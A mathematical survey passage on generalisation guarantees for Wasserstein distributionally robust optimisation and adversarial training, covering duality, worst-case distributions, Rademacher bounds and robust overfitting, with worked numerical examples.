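# Generalisation guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust learning and for adversarial training

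## The two training problems and the two kinds of guarantee

A machine-learning model that fits its training data well can still do badly on new data, because the sample was small or because the new data differ from the old. Robust training methods guard against this by fitting the model to a worst case instead of to the sample. Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, or Wasserstein DRO, takes the worst case over all probability distributions close to the sample, where two distributions are "close" if one can be turned into the other without moving much probability mass very far. Adversarial training takes the worst case separately for each training input. It shifts the input by a small amount in whichever direction most increases the model's error, and fits the model to the shifted inputs. Researchers have proved theorems about how both methods perform on new data. They call all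 of these theorems generalisation guarantees, although they often bound different quantities.

The two methods have different origins. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the distributional approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. For decades, researchers described uncertainty through such moments. But very different distributions can share the same moments, and from about 2013 researchers turned to sets containing every distribution within some distance of the observed data. Adversarial training grew out of the discovery that changes too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated it as an optimisation problem with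 an inner maximum, which is the version defined below.

### Ordinary training

Let $z$ be a data point. In classification $z=(x,y)$, with an input $x$ of dimension $d$ and a label $y$. A model $h$ incurs a loss $f(z)=\ell(h(x),y)$ on it, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is convenient to work with the loss function $f$ directly, so that choosing a model means choosing $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$. Write $P$ for the true distribution of the data, $z_1,\dots,z_n$ for $n$ independent samples from it, and $P_n$ for the empirical distribution, which puts mass $1/n$ on each sample. The population risk and the empirical risk of $f$ are

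$$R(f)=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}[f(z)],\qquad R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(z_i).$$

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, picks the $f$ with the smallest $R_n(f)$, but the user cares about $R(f)$. The difference $R(f)-R_n(f)$ is the generalisation gap.

For a loss fixed before the data arrive, the empirical risk is correct on average. Training spoils this, because it selects $f$ after looking at the sample. Take 1,024 classifiers that all guess yes-or-no labels by coin flips, and test them on ten points. Each has a population error of 50%, yet with a probability of about 63% at least one of them gets all ten right, and empirical risk minimisation would pick that one. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general form of the effect in one line:

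$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_n(f)\Big]\;\le\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathbb E[R_n(f)]\;=\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f).$$

The inequality holds because the minimiser on the left can depend on the sample, while the one on the right must be fixed before the sample is drawn. So the training risk of the selected model is, on average, below the lowest risk attainable with full knowledge of $P$, while its true risk is never below that value. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and in machine learning it is called overfitting.

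### The Wasserstein distance and its ball

If the trouble is that $P_n$ differs from $P$, one remedy is to ask for good performance on every distribution that resembles $P_n$. That takes a measure of resemblance. The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ between distributions $Q$ and $Q'$ is

$$W_p(Q,Q')=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[\|z-z'\|^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over transport plans, that is, joint distributions of $(z,z')$ in which $z$ alone has distribution $Q$ and $z'$ alone has distribution $Q'$. The usual picture is of two piles of earth. A plan lists how much earth goes from each place to each other place, moving a unit of earth costs the distance to the power $p$, and the infimum picks the cheapest plan.

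For example, let $Q$ put mass one third on each of 0, 1 and 2, and let $Q'$ put mass one third on each of 1, 2 and 3. One plan shifts every third by 1. Another leaves the mass at 1 and 2 in place and moves the mass at 0 to 3. At order 1 the plans tie, because the average distance moved is 1 under both. Order 2 uses the root mean square distance, which is still 1 for the first plan but $\sqrt{9/3}\approx1.73$ for the second. The Wasserstein distance between $Q$ and $Q'$ is therefore 1 at both orders, but the second plan attains it only at order 1.

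The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P_n$ is the set of all $Q$ with $W_p(Q,P_n)\le\rho$. A main reason for using it is that it contains continuous as well as discrete distributions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a ball in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular alternative, contains only distributions that give positive mass to every training sample. A true distribution with a density gives each single point zero mass, so it lies outside every such ball, however large the sample.

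The distributionally robust risk of $f$ is its worst average loss over the ball. One can centre the ball at the sample or at the truth:

$$R_n^\rho(f)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[f],\qquad R^\rho(f)=\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[f].$$

Wasserstein DRO solves $\min_{f\in\mathcal F}R_n^\rho(f)$, which is ordinary training when $\rho=0$. The supremum in $R_n^\rho(f)$ is over infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula reduces it to an optimisation over a single number.

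Suppose the sample consists of the points 0, 1 and 2, and a loss equals 1 at every point from 5 upwards and 0 below. The empirical risk is zero. With $p=1$ and $\rho=1$, an adversary can move the sample at 2, which carries a third of the mass, by a distance of 3 and leave the other two in place. The average distance moved is exactly 1, and the worst-case risk is 1/3. With $p=2$ and the same radius, only one ninth of the mass can move that far, because $\tfrac19\cdot3^2=1$, so the adversary splits the mass at 2 and the worst-case risk drops to 1/9. In both cases the radius limits an average over the whole distribution, so the adversary can move some of the mass far and leave the rest in place.

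For labelled data, *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) adds a penalty $\kappa$ to the transport cost whenever a move changes the label. The adversary can relabel some of the data if $\kappa$ is finite, but can change only the inputs if $\kappa$ is infinite. The infinite case is the one to compare with attacks on images.

Authors also measure the radius in different units, which matters when comparing their rates. Le and Malick bound the transport cost itself, so with cost $\|z-z'\|^p$ their radius corresponds to $\rho^p$ in the notation above. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, use order 2 with a factor $\tfrac12$ in front of the squared distance, so their distance is $W_2/\sqrt2$.

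### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues begin from the attacker. One first fixes the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input, and only then trains a model to withstand them. The common choice for images allows every pixel to change by at most $\epsilon$, which is a ball in the maximum norm. Define the pointwise robust loss as the largest loss within reach of the attacker:

$$f_\epsilon(x,y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ell(h(x'),y).$$

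Adversarial training then solves

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ R_n(f_\epsilon)=\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell(h(x_i'),y_i).$$

The empirical pointwise robust risk is thus the ordinary empirical risk of the modified loss $f_\epsilon$, and the population version is $R(f_\epsilon)$. Since the attacker may leave a point unchanged, $f_\epsilon\ge f$ everywhere, so $R(f_\epsilon)\ge R(f)$.

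Here every point has its own budget, and what the attacker saves on one point is no use on another. In the invented case above with $\epsilon=1$, the samples 0, 1 and 2 can reach 3 at most, the loss starts at 5, and the pointwise robust risk is zero where the Wasserstein adversary achieved 1/3. (One can still write the pointwise attack as a Wasserstein ball, of infinite order.)

For a neural network, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly at scale. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss and returns to the nearest allowed input if the step has left the allowed set. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random places around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse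 inputs, but it doesn't prove that none exist. A robust error measured with PGD is therefore a lower bound on the true one, and this applies to every experimental figure for $R_n(f_\epsilon)$ or $R(f_\epsilon)$.

### Covering numbers and Rademacher complexity

The coin-flipping classifiers show why a bound for one fixed loss is not enough: the proof has to control all losses that training might select, simultaneously. With a finite number $N$ of losses taking values between 0 and 1, this is easy. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that any single one strays from its mean, and adding up the chances gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a deviation of at most $\sqrt{\log(2N/\delta)/(2n)}$ for all $N$ of them. For the 1,024 coin-flippers and 10,000 test points in place of ten, that comes to 2.3 percentage points at 95% probability. An infinite class needs an approximation first.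 The sup-norm covering number $N(t)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every loss in $\mathcal F$ stays within $t$ of one of them at all data points at once. Applying the finite argument to those functions and paying $t$ twice for the approximation gives

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}|R(f)-R_n(f)|\;\le\;2t+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N(t)/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $k$ parameters index the class smoothly, $N(t)$ grows at most like $(C/t)^k$ for some constant $C$, and the bound is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ up to a logarithm. Le and Malick use a refinement, Dudley's entropy integral $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(t)}\,dt$, which combines all levels of accuracy and grows like $\sqrt k$. (They count functions that lie at least $t$ apart, which changes only constants.) Approximation in the sup-norm is a demanding requirement, but it suits robust problems because two losses that differ by at most $t$ everywhere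 have worst-case risks over any ball that also differ by at most $t$. The drawback is that the bound grows with $k$. For a network with ten million parameters and 50,000 training images, $\sqrt{k/n}\approx14$, so the bound is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1.

Rademacher complexity measures the size of a class on the actual sample instead. Draw independent random signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$ and ask how well the best-suited loss in the class can line up with them:

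$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(z_i)\Big].$$

A single loss scores zero, because it cannot adapt to the signs. A class of 0–1 losses rich enough to produce every pattern on the sample scores 1/2. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, quote the standard theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

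$$R(f)\le R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

When the Rademacher complexity is 1/2, the complexity term alone is 1 and the bound is vacuous. For smaller classes, the method often does better than counting parameters, because the complexity typically depends on the magnitudes of the weights and the data. The theorem does not require $f$ to be an ordinary loss, so it also holds for the class $\mathcal F_\epsilon$ of all pointwise robust losses $f_\epsilon$. The remaining difficulty is estimating $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F_\epsilon)$. Yin and colleagues also note that, conversely, the largest gap in a class is at least of the order of its Rademacher complexity. A large $\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F_\epsilon)$ therefore means that some model in the class has a large robust gap, though training need not find that model.

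Both tools also apply to Wasserstein distributionally robust learning. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) derives one set of results from covering numbers and another from a localised form of Rademacher complexity.

### Certificates and robust gaps

A user of Wasserstein DRO ends up with a number, the worst-case risk $R_n^\rho(f)$, computed from the sample. It would be useful to know that the true risk is no higher. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call such a data-based upper bound a certificate for the out-of-sample performance of a decision, and call the probability that it holds its reliability. Extending the word slightly, let a certificate be the guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

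$$R(f)\le R_n^\rho(f)\qquad\text{for all }f\in\mathcal F.$$

In ordinary training, the objective $R_n(f)$ tends to lie below $R(f)$, so it does not give an upper bound on $R(f)$ by itself. A bound such as the Rademacher bound has to add a correction.

A certificate is trivially true when $\rho$ is very large, because the worst case is then the maximum of the loss. The mathematical work is in making $\rho$ small. Gao describes the choice as a balance, since too small a radius reduces the method to ordinary training and too large a radius makes it overly conservative. The statistician chooses the radius here to account for the error in $P_n$, so it can shrink as $n$ grows and that error falls. The left side of the inequality is the ordinary risk, with no adversary.

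Adversarial robustness has a different target. The defender wants to know how the trained model will fare when someone attacks new inputs, and what training shows is how it fares when someone attacks the old ones. The robust generalisation gap is the difference,

$$R(f_\epsilon)-R_n(f_\epsilon),$$

or, for Wasserstein balls, $R^\rho(f)-R_n^\rho(f)$. The same budget appears on both sides, and the threat sets it. Collecting more photographs doesn't make the attacker any weaker, so $\epsilon$ stays where it is as $n$ grows. Experimenters measure the gap in accuracies. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, defines it as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set under a given attack, by default ten steps of PGD. Because a fixed attack can miss bad inputs on both sets, and not necessarily equally often, the measured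 gap may be off in either direction.

Suppose a classifier has a robust training error of 20%, an ordinary test error of 15% and a robust test error of 50%, where both test errors are exact population values. The certificate's inequality holds, since 20% is more than 15%. It also holds for Wasserstein DRO at radius $\epsilon$, because moving every sample by at most $\epsilon$ keeps the distribution inside the ball, so the distributionally robust risk is at least 20%. But the robust gap is 30 percentage points, and a defender who relied on the robust training error would find attacks succeeding two and a half times as often as expected.

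A simple identity accounts for the 30 points:

$$R(f_\epsilon)-R_n(f_\epsilon)=\big[R(f_\epsilon)-R(f)\big]-\big[R_n(f_\epsilon)-R(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the damage that attacks do on new data, here 35 points. The second is the slack in the certificate, here 5 points. The inequality holds exactly when the slack is not negative, so it shows only that the gap is no larger than the damage, 35 points.

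A good bound on the robust gap always yields an approximate certificate: since $R(f)\le R(f_\epsilon)$, the ordinary risk exceeds the empirical robust risk by at most the gap. The exact certificate can still fail. If the robust training error is 20%, the ordinary test error 21% and the robust test error 22%, the gap is only 2 points, but the ordinary test error is 1 point above the robust training error. Even an exact certificate, by contrast, places almost no limit on the gap.

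Sensible classifiers can show the 20–15–50 pattern. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, study an extreme form of it, with ordinary test error and robust training error both close to zero while robust test error stays substantial. Their construction assumes that the two classes lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, and starts from a classifier that is accurate on natural data but easy to attack. Inside the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each training point, it replaces the classifier's answer with that point's label. Attacks on the training points then always fail. Accuracy on natural data doesn't suffer, because the separation of the classes ensures that any natural input inside such a ball has the same label as the training point. Away from the training points, the classifier is as easy to attack as before. Trained networks come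 close to this pattern in practice. Yin and colleagues cite an adversarially trained image classifier with 96% robust accuracy on its training set and 47% on the test set.

The guarantee researchers look for depends mostly on their field. In operations research and statistics, the typical user sets stock levels or chooses a portfolio from past data, then faces ordinary future conditions that nobody has tampered with. That user needs a certificate, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, Gao, Azizian and colleagues, and Le and Malick all work towards one. Research on adversarial robustness mostly concerns the gap, and much of it deals with robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented across several image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists robust generalisation as a persistent challenge. The terms used in the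 literature do not clearly distinguish the two questions. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, who come from optimisation, describe adversarial training as a way to improve a model's generalisation performance, while Mądry and colleagues present it as a security guarantee against every attack of a specified kind.

The division is not complete. Gao names three groups that had adversarial learning and shifts between training and deployment in mind and proved bounds for Wasserstein DRO at a radius that stays fixed as the sample size grows: Lee and Raginsky, Sinha and colleagues, and Najafi and colleagues.

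## How the worst case over a Wasserstein ball is computed

The dual formula mentioned in the previous section expresses the distributionally robust risk $R_n^\rho(f)$ as the minimum of a convex function of a single variable, the Lagrange multiplier on the transport constraint. The short derivation also shows what the worst distributions look like and where they differ from those produced by a pointwise attack.

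### Putting a price on transport

A distribution $Q$ in the ball comes with a transport plan, which sends the mass $1/n$ at each sample $z_i$ somewhere. Let $Q_i$ describe where the mass from $z_i$ ends up, whether in one place or spread over many. Then $Q$ is the average of the $Q_i$, and the worst-case problem becomes

$$R_n^\rho(f)=\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z'\sim Q_i}[f(z')]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{z'\sim Q_i}\big[\|z'-z_i\|^p\big]\le\rho^p.$$

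The objective is a sum of separate terms, one per sample. Only the constraint links the samples, since an adversary who uses more of the transport budget on one sample has less left for the others. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, working with $p=1$, remove this link with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge0$, and the same step works for any $p$. The step drops the constraint, subtracts the transport cost from the budget, and adds $\lambda$ times the result to the average loss. For any distribution in the ball, the added term is non-negative, so the new problem's value is at least as large as the original's.

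With the constraint gone, the adversary can treat each sample on its own. Spreading the mass of a sample over several places gains nothing, because an average never exceeds the largest value, so all of it may as well go to the single best destination. Choosing the price that gives the smallest bound leads to

$$R_n^\rho(f)\;\le\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z'}\big[f(z')-\lambda\|z'-z_i\|^p\big]\Big\}.$$

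Strong duality is the theorem that the two sides are equal.

The small example from the previous section can serve as a check. The samples are 0, 1 and 2, the radius is 1, and the loss is 1 at 5 and above, and 0 below 5. The sample at 2 is a distance of 3 from the loss region, so for $p=2$ its inner supremum is $\max(0,1-3^2\lambda)=\max(0,1-9\lambda)$. The other two samples give $\max(0,1-16\lambda)$ and $\max(0,1-25\lambda)$. The expression in braces falls until $\lambda=1/9$ and then rises. Its minimum is 1/9, the value found earlier by moving the mass directly. For $p=1$ the same calculation gives 1/3, which also matches the earlier value.

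### Why the two sides agree

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, published general proofs of strong duality within days of each other. Both proofs allow any reference distribution in place of $P_n$ and require $f$ to be upper semicontinuous, so at a jump it takes the higher value. Gao and Kleywegt use a power of a distance as the transport cost. Blanchet and Murthy allow any lower semicontinuous cost that is zero only when nothing moves, including one that adds a finite penalty for changing a label. Blanchet and Murthy also remark that Gao and Kleywegt's proof seems to assume that closed balls are compact, which is true for data in $\mathbb R^d$ but not for the random paths that interest them. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in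 *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, later gave an elementary proof for arbitrary transport costs and measurable losses, provided that an interchangeability principle holds, which amounts to a measurability condition.

Gao and Kleywegt's proof constructs the worst distribution from the dual problem. The inner supremum at a sample is a supremum of straight lines in $\lambda$, so it is convex in $\lambda$, and its slope is minus the transport cost of the adversary's chosen move. The slope of the whole dual objective is therefore $\rho^p$ minus the average transport cost. This slope is negative when $\lambda$ is so small that the adversary moves mass further than the ball allows, and positive when $\lambda$ is so large that the average cost falls below $\rho^p$. At the minimiser $\lambda^*$, the adversary can make the average cost exactly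 $\rho^p$, if necessary by splitting some mass between two destinations that both attain the inner supremum. The resulting distribution lies in the ball, and its average loss is the average of the inner suprema plus $\lambda^*\rho^p$. This equals the dual value, so the upper bound is tight.

Two cases need separate treatment. If $\lambda^*=0$, the budget is enough to move all the mass to where the loss $f$ is largest, so the worst-case risk is the maximum of $f$. If the best destination is infinitely far away, the construction only comes arbitrarily close to the dual value.

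The theorem is useful only if $f$ does not grow too fast. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the example of a single sample at 0 with $f(z)=z^2$ and $p=1$. Moving mass $\rho/t$ from 0 to the point $t$ gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance exactly $\rho$, with average loss $\rho t$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive radius. Gao and Kleywegt define the growth rate $\gamma$ of a loss as the upper limit of $(f(z')-f(z))/\|z'-z\|^p$ as $z'$ goes to infinity. If $\gamma$ is finite, both sides of the duality formula are finite, and if $\gamma$ is infinite and $\rho>0$, both are infinite. If $\gamma$ is infinite and $\rho=0$, duality can fail, because the worst case is then the empirical risk while the dual value can be infinite. A quadratic loss therefore needs $p\ge2$, while bounded and Lipschitz losses work with every order.

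### When the inner maximum is tractable

Duality replaces the search over distributions with $n$ searches over points, but each of those may still be hard. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn identified a large class of losses for which they are easy. The best earlier method relied on global optimisation and could not guarantee finding the optimum. Suppose $f$ is the largest of $K$ concave functions on a convex data space. Each function remains concave after the transport cost is subtracted, so standard algorithms can maximise it reliably, and the inner supremum is the largest of the $K$ results. The whole problem then becomes one finite convex programme. It is a linear programme if the pieces are affine, the data space is a polytope, and distance is measured in the 1-norm or the maximum norm. The class covers the hinge loss of a linear classifier and the probability that a random point falls inside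 or outside a polytope.

This method is mostly impractical for deep networks, because each concave piece can account for at most one isolated local maximum of the loss, and a network's loss can have a huge number of them. The alternative is gradient ascent on $f(z')-\lambda\|z'-z_i\|^p$, which resembles a PGD attack but with a penalty on distance instead of a hard limit. Any penalty weight $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound on the worst-case risk if the inner suprema are computed exactly, but gradient ascent, as in PGD, may stop at a lesser maximum and give a value that is too low. A theorem about $R_n^\rho(f)$ therefore doesn't automatically apply to the value computed when training a network.

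### The shape of the worst distribution

Gao and Kleywegt show that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, one is supported on at most $n+1$ points. In it, all but one of the samples move whole (some by a distance of zero), and the remaining one is split between at most two destinations. To see why, suppose each sample has two candidate destinations, both optimal for the multiplier $\lambda^*$. Choosing how to divide each sample's mass between them is a linear programme whose only constraint, apart from the fractions lying between 0 and 1, is the transport budget. It therefore has a solution in which at most one fraction is strictly between 0 and 1. In the example with $p=2$, a third of the mass at 2 moves to 5 and the rest stays, so the worst-case distribution is supported on the four points 0, 1, 2 and 5.

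A worst-case distribution may not exist. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single sample at 0, the loss $f(z)=\max(0,z-1)$ and $p=1$. Moving a fraction $1/k$ of the mass to the point $k\rho$ uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of $\rho-1/k$ once $k\rho$ exceeds 1. The supremum is $\rho$, but no distribution attains it, because the adversary can always do slightly better by moving less mass further. This can't happen on a compact data space. The example is still a reason for caution about small orders, since at $p=1$ the worst case can consist of moving a vanishing share of the data to places where no realistic data point would be.

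### One budget for all samples

Since at most one sample splits, one could almost do without distributions and just move the data points. Gao and Kleywegt make this precise. Replace each sample by $K$ copies of weight $1/(nK)$, and let the adversary move the copy $z_{ik}$ freely subject to a single budget:

$$v_K=\sup\Big\{\frac1{nK}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K f(z_{ik})\;:\;\frac1{nK}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K\|z_{ik}-z_i\|^p\le\rho^p\Big\}.$$

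This is a robust optimisation problem of the older kind, with a set of permitted perturbations and no probabilities to choose. Every permitted perturbation corresponds to a distribution in the ball, so $v_K\le R_n^\rho(f)$. What $v_K$ misses is the part of the split sample that does not fit into whole copies. If $|f(z)-f(z')|\le L\|z-z'\|+M$ for all pairs of points, and the price $\lambda^*$ is above the growth rate $\gamma$, then

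$$R_n^\rho(f)\le v_K+\frac{M+LD}{nK}$$

for a constant $D$ that does not depend on $K$. For a concave loss on a convex data space, $K=1$ is already exact. In the running example with $p=2$ it is not. Moving the whole sample at 2 would use three times the budget, so $v_1=0$, while three copies allow one of them to move and give $v_3=1/9$, the exact value.

For a loss between 0 and 1 one can take $L=0$ and $M=1$. Even with a single copy per sample, the error is then at most $1/n$, which for 50,000 training images is 0.002 percentage points. So the splitting of mass, which looks like the distinctive feature of a distributional adversary, hardly matters for a large sample. Up to that tiny error, Wasserstein DRO moves each training point to one new position, just as adversarial training does, and the two differ in their constraints:

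$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|z_i'-z_i\|^p\le\rho^p\qquad\text{against}\qquad\max_{i}\|z_i'-z_i\|\le\epsilon.$$

When $\epsilon=\rho$, the right-hand condition implies the left-hand one. The converse fails for every finite $p$, and the left-hand condition becomes the right-hand one only as $p\to\infty$.

### The worst case as a penalty

For many losses the dual formula reduces to ordinary training plus a penalty on how fast the loss varies. Take $p=1$ and let $f$ have Lipschitz constant $L$, so that moving a point by a distance $t$ raises the loss by at most $Lt$. At the price $\lambda=L$ such a move also costs $Lt$, so the adversary gains nothing by it and each inner supremum is just $f(z_i)$. Hence

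$$R_n^\rho(f)\le R_n(f)+\rho L.$$

Equality holds if the loss also grows at rate $L$ at infinity, that is, if $\gamma=L$. With a dual multiplier below $L$, the adversary could then increase the loss minus the transport penalty without limit by moving mass ever further away, so the minimising multiplier can't be below $L$. Consider a linear classifier with weights $w$, labels that the adversary may not change, and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-y\,w^\top x)$ on all of $\mathbb R^d$. Its growth rate and its Lipschitz constant both equal $\|w\|_*$, the largest value of $w^\top v$ over vectors $v$ of norm at most 1. Wasserstein DRO of order 1 therefore minimises the average hinge loss plus $\rho\|w\|_*$, a regulariser that statisticians used long before anyone connected it with transport.

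The condition at infinity matters because $\rho L$ may overstate the worst-case increase in expected loss when the data space or the loss is bounded. In the example with $f(z)=\max(0,z-1)$ and a sample at 0, the loss is flat around the only data point, but the penalty is still the full $\rho$ because the adversary can exploit the slope far from the data. If the data space ends at 10, the adversary does best (for $\rho\le10$) by moving mass $\rho/10$ to 10, where the loss is 9, and the increase drops to $0.9\rho$.

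For $p=2$, distant moves are expensive and the slope at the data takes over. Let the norm be Euclidean and suppose that the gradient of $f$ is Lipschitz on all of $\mathbb R^d$ with constant $h$. Write

$$G=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla f(z_i)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

for the root-mean-square gradient norm on the sample. Then

$$\big|R_n^\rho(f)-R_n(f)-\rho\,G\big|\le\frac{h\rho^2}{2}.$$

The proof uses a Taylor expansion. When a sample moves by $\Delta$, its loss changes by $\nabla f(z_i)^\top\Delta$, up to an error of at most $h\|\Delta\|^2/2$. Averaged over a transport plan in the ball, the error is at most $h\rho^2/2$ and the linear term is at most $\rho\,G$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, let the adversary move each sample by $\rho\,\nabla f(z_i)/G$, so that the mean squared distance is $\rho^2$ and the linear term is exactly $\rho\,G$.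 (If $G=0$, the adversary can leave the data unchanged.) Because the samples share one budget, the adversary can move each one in proportion to the size of its gradient.

The quadratic loss $f(z)=z^2$ on the real line, whose worst-case risk is infinite at $p=1$, shows that the error term can't be improved. If $m$ is the root mean square of the samples, the worst-case risk of order 2 is $(m+\rho)^2=m^2+2m\rho+\rho^2$. Here $G=2m$ and $h=2$, so the remainder $\rho^2$ equals $h\rho^2/2$.

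Both penalties are forms of what *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) calls variation regularisation. If the radius shrinks as data accumulate, the $\rho^2$ error shrinks faster than the penalty and the approximation improves. At a fixed radius the error need not be small, and a network with a sharply curved loss can have a very large $h$. A network built from rectified linear units generally has no Lipschitz gradient, because the units have a kink at zero. For the 0–1 loss both penalties are useless because the loss jumps.

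### Worst-case error rates

The 0–1 loss is nevertheless the easiest case to solve directly. Let $A$ be the region where a classifier errs, including its boundary, and let $D_i$ be the distance from sample $i$ to $A$. Blanchet and Murthy note that the inner supremum is then $\max(0,\,1-\lambda D_i^p)$, because the adversary either moves the sample the shortest distance into $A$ or leaves it in place. At $\lambda^*$, samples with $D_i^p$ below $1/\lambda^*$ move to the nearest error and those above it stay. The adversary is therefore greedy, moving the samples nearest $A$ first until the budget runs out.

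Now take a threshold classifier that gets every sample right, with every sample at distance 0.5 from the boundary, and set $\rho=0.1$. The dual objective is $0.1^p\lambda+\max(0,1-0.5^p\lambda)$. It reaches its minimum at $\lambda^*=0.5^{-p}$, where it equals

$$\Big(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\Big)^p.$$

The worst-case error is thus 20% for $p=1$, 4% for $p=2$ and about one in ten million for $p=10$. With 1,000 samples, the adversary can push 200 across the boundary for $p=1$, 40 for $p=2$ and about a ten-thousandth of one sample for $p=10$. An attack that moves each point by at most 0.1 causes no error, since every sample stays at least 0.4 from the boundary.

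The greedy rule also allows a comparison with pointwise attacks when the samples lie at varying distances from the error region. Blanchet and Murthy show that if this distance $D$ has a continuous distribution, the worst-case error is the probability that $D\le r$, where $r=(1/\lambda^*)^{1/p}$. This equals the error under a pointwise attack of budget $r$. If $\rho$ is too small to move every point into the error region, $r$ solves $\mathbb E[D^p\,;\,D\le r]=\rho^p$, where the expectation counts only points with $D\le r$. The budget $r$ is never below $\rho$, and it depends on the classifier. If $D$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and $\rho=0.1$, then $r$ is 0.45 at order 1 and 0.31 at order 2. The table adds a third invented classifier, with 5% of its points very close to the boundary and the rest far away.

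| Distances to the boundary | Pointwise attack, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Wasserstein, $p=1$, $\rho=0.1$ | Wasserstein, $p=2$, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 10% | 45% | 31% |
| 5% at 0.05, 95% at 10 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

The classifier in the top row is the better choice against attacks of size 0.1, because none of them can fool it. Wasserstein DRO of order 1 with the same radius would select the classifier in the bottom row, because few inputs lie near its decision boundary, even though attacks of size 0.1 succeed on one input in twenty.

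## Guarantees from a ball that contains the true distribution

If the Wasserstein ball around the sample contains $P$, the certificate $R(f)\le R_n^\rho(f)$ holds, because $R_n^\rho(f)$ is the worst-case risk over all distributions in the ball. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn complete the argument by finding a radius at which the ball contains $P$ with high probability.

### The argument in steps

They work at order 1 and assume that $P$ has light tails, meaning that for some exponent $a>1$

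$$A=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\exp(\|z\|^a)\big]<\infty.$$

Every distribution on a bounded set satisfies this condition, including any distribution of images with pixel values between 0 and 1. A normal distribution satisfies it with $a=1.5$, but an exponential distribution narrowly fails it.

Some condition on the tails is necessary, because a sample gives no information about regions where it has no points. *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives the example of a density proportional to $\|z\|^{-q-d}$ outside the unit ball. For every $n$, there is at least a fixed positive probability that no sample lies beyond radius $n^{1/q}$, although probability mass of order $1/n$ lies beyond $2n^{1/q}$. Any transport plan must then move that mass at least $n^{1/q}$, so $W_1(P,P_n)$ is at least of order $n^{1/q-1}$. For $q=1.25$,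 this lower bound is of order $n^{-0.2}$, even in one dimension.

Under the light-tail assumption, a concentration inequality from the same paper bounds the probability that the sample is far from the truth. For every $n$ and every $d\ne2$,

$$\Pr\big[W_1(P,P_n)\ge\rho\big]\le\begin{cases}c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,n\,\rho^{\max(d,2)}\big)&\text{if }\rho\le1,\\[2pt] c_1\exp\!\big(-c_2\,n\,\rho^{a}\big)&\text{if }\rho>1,\end{cases}$$

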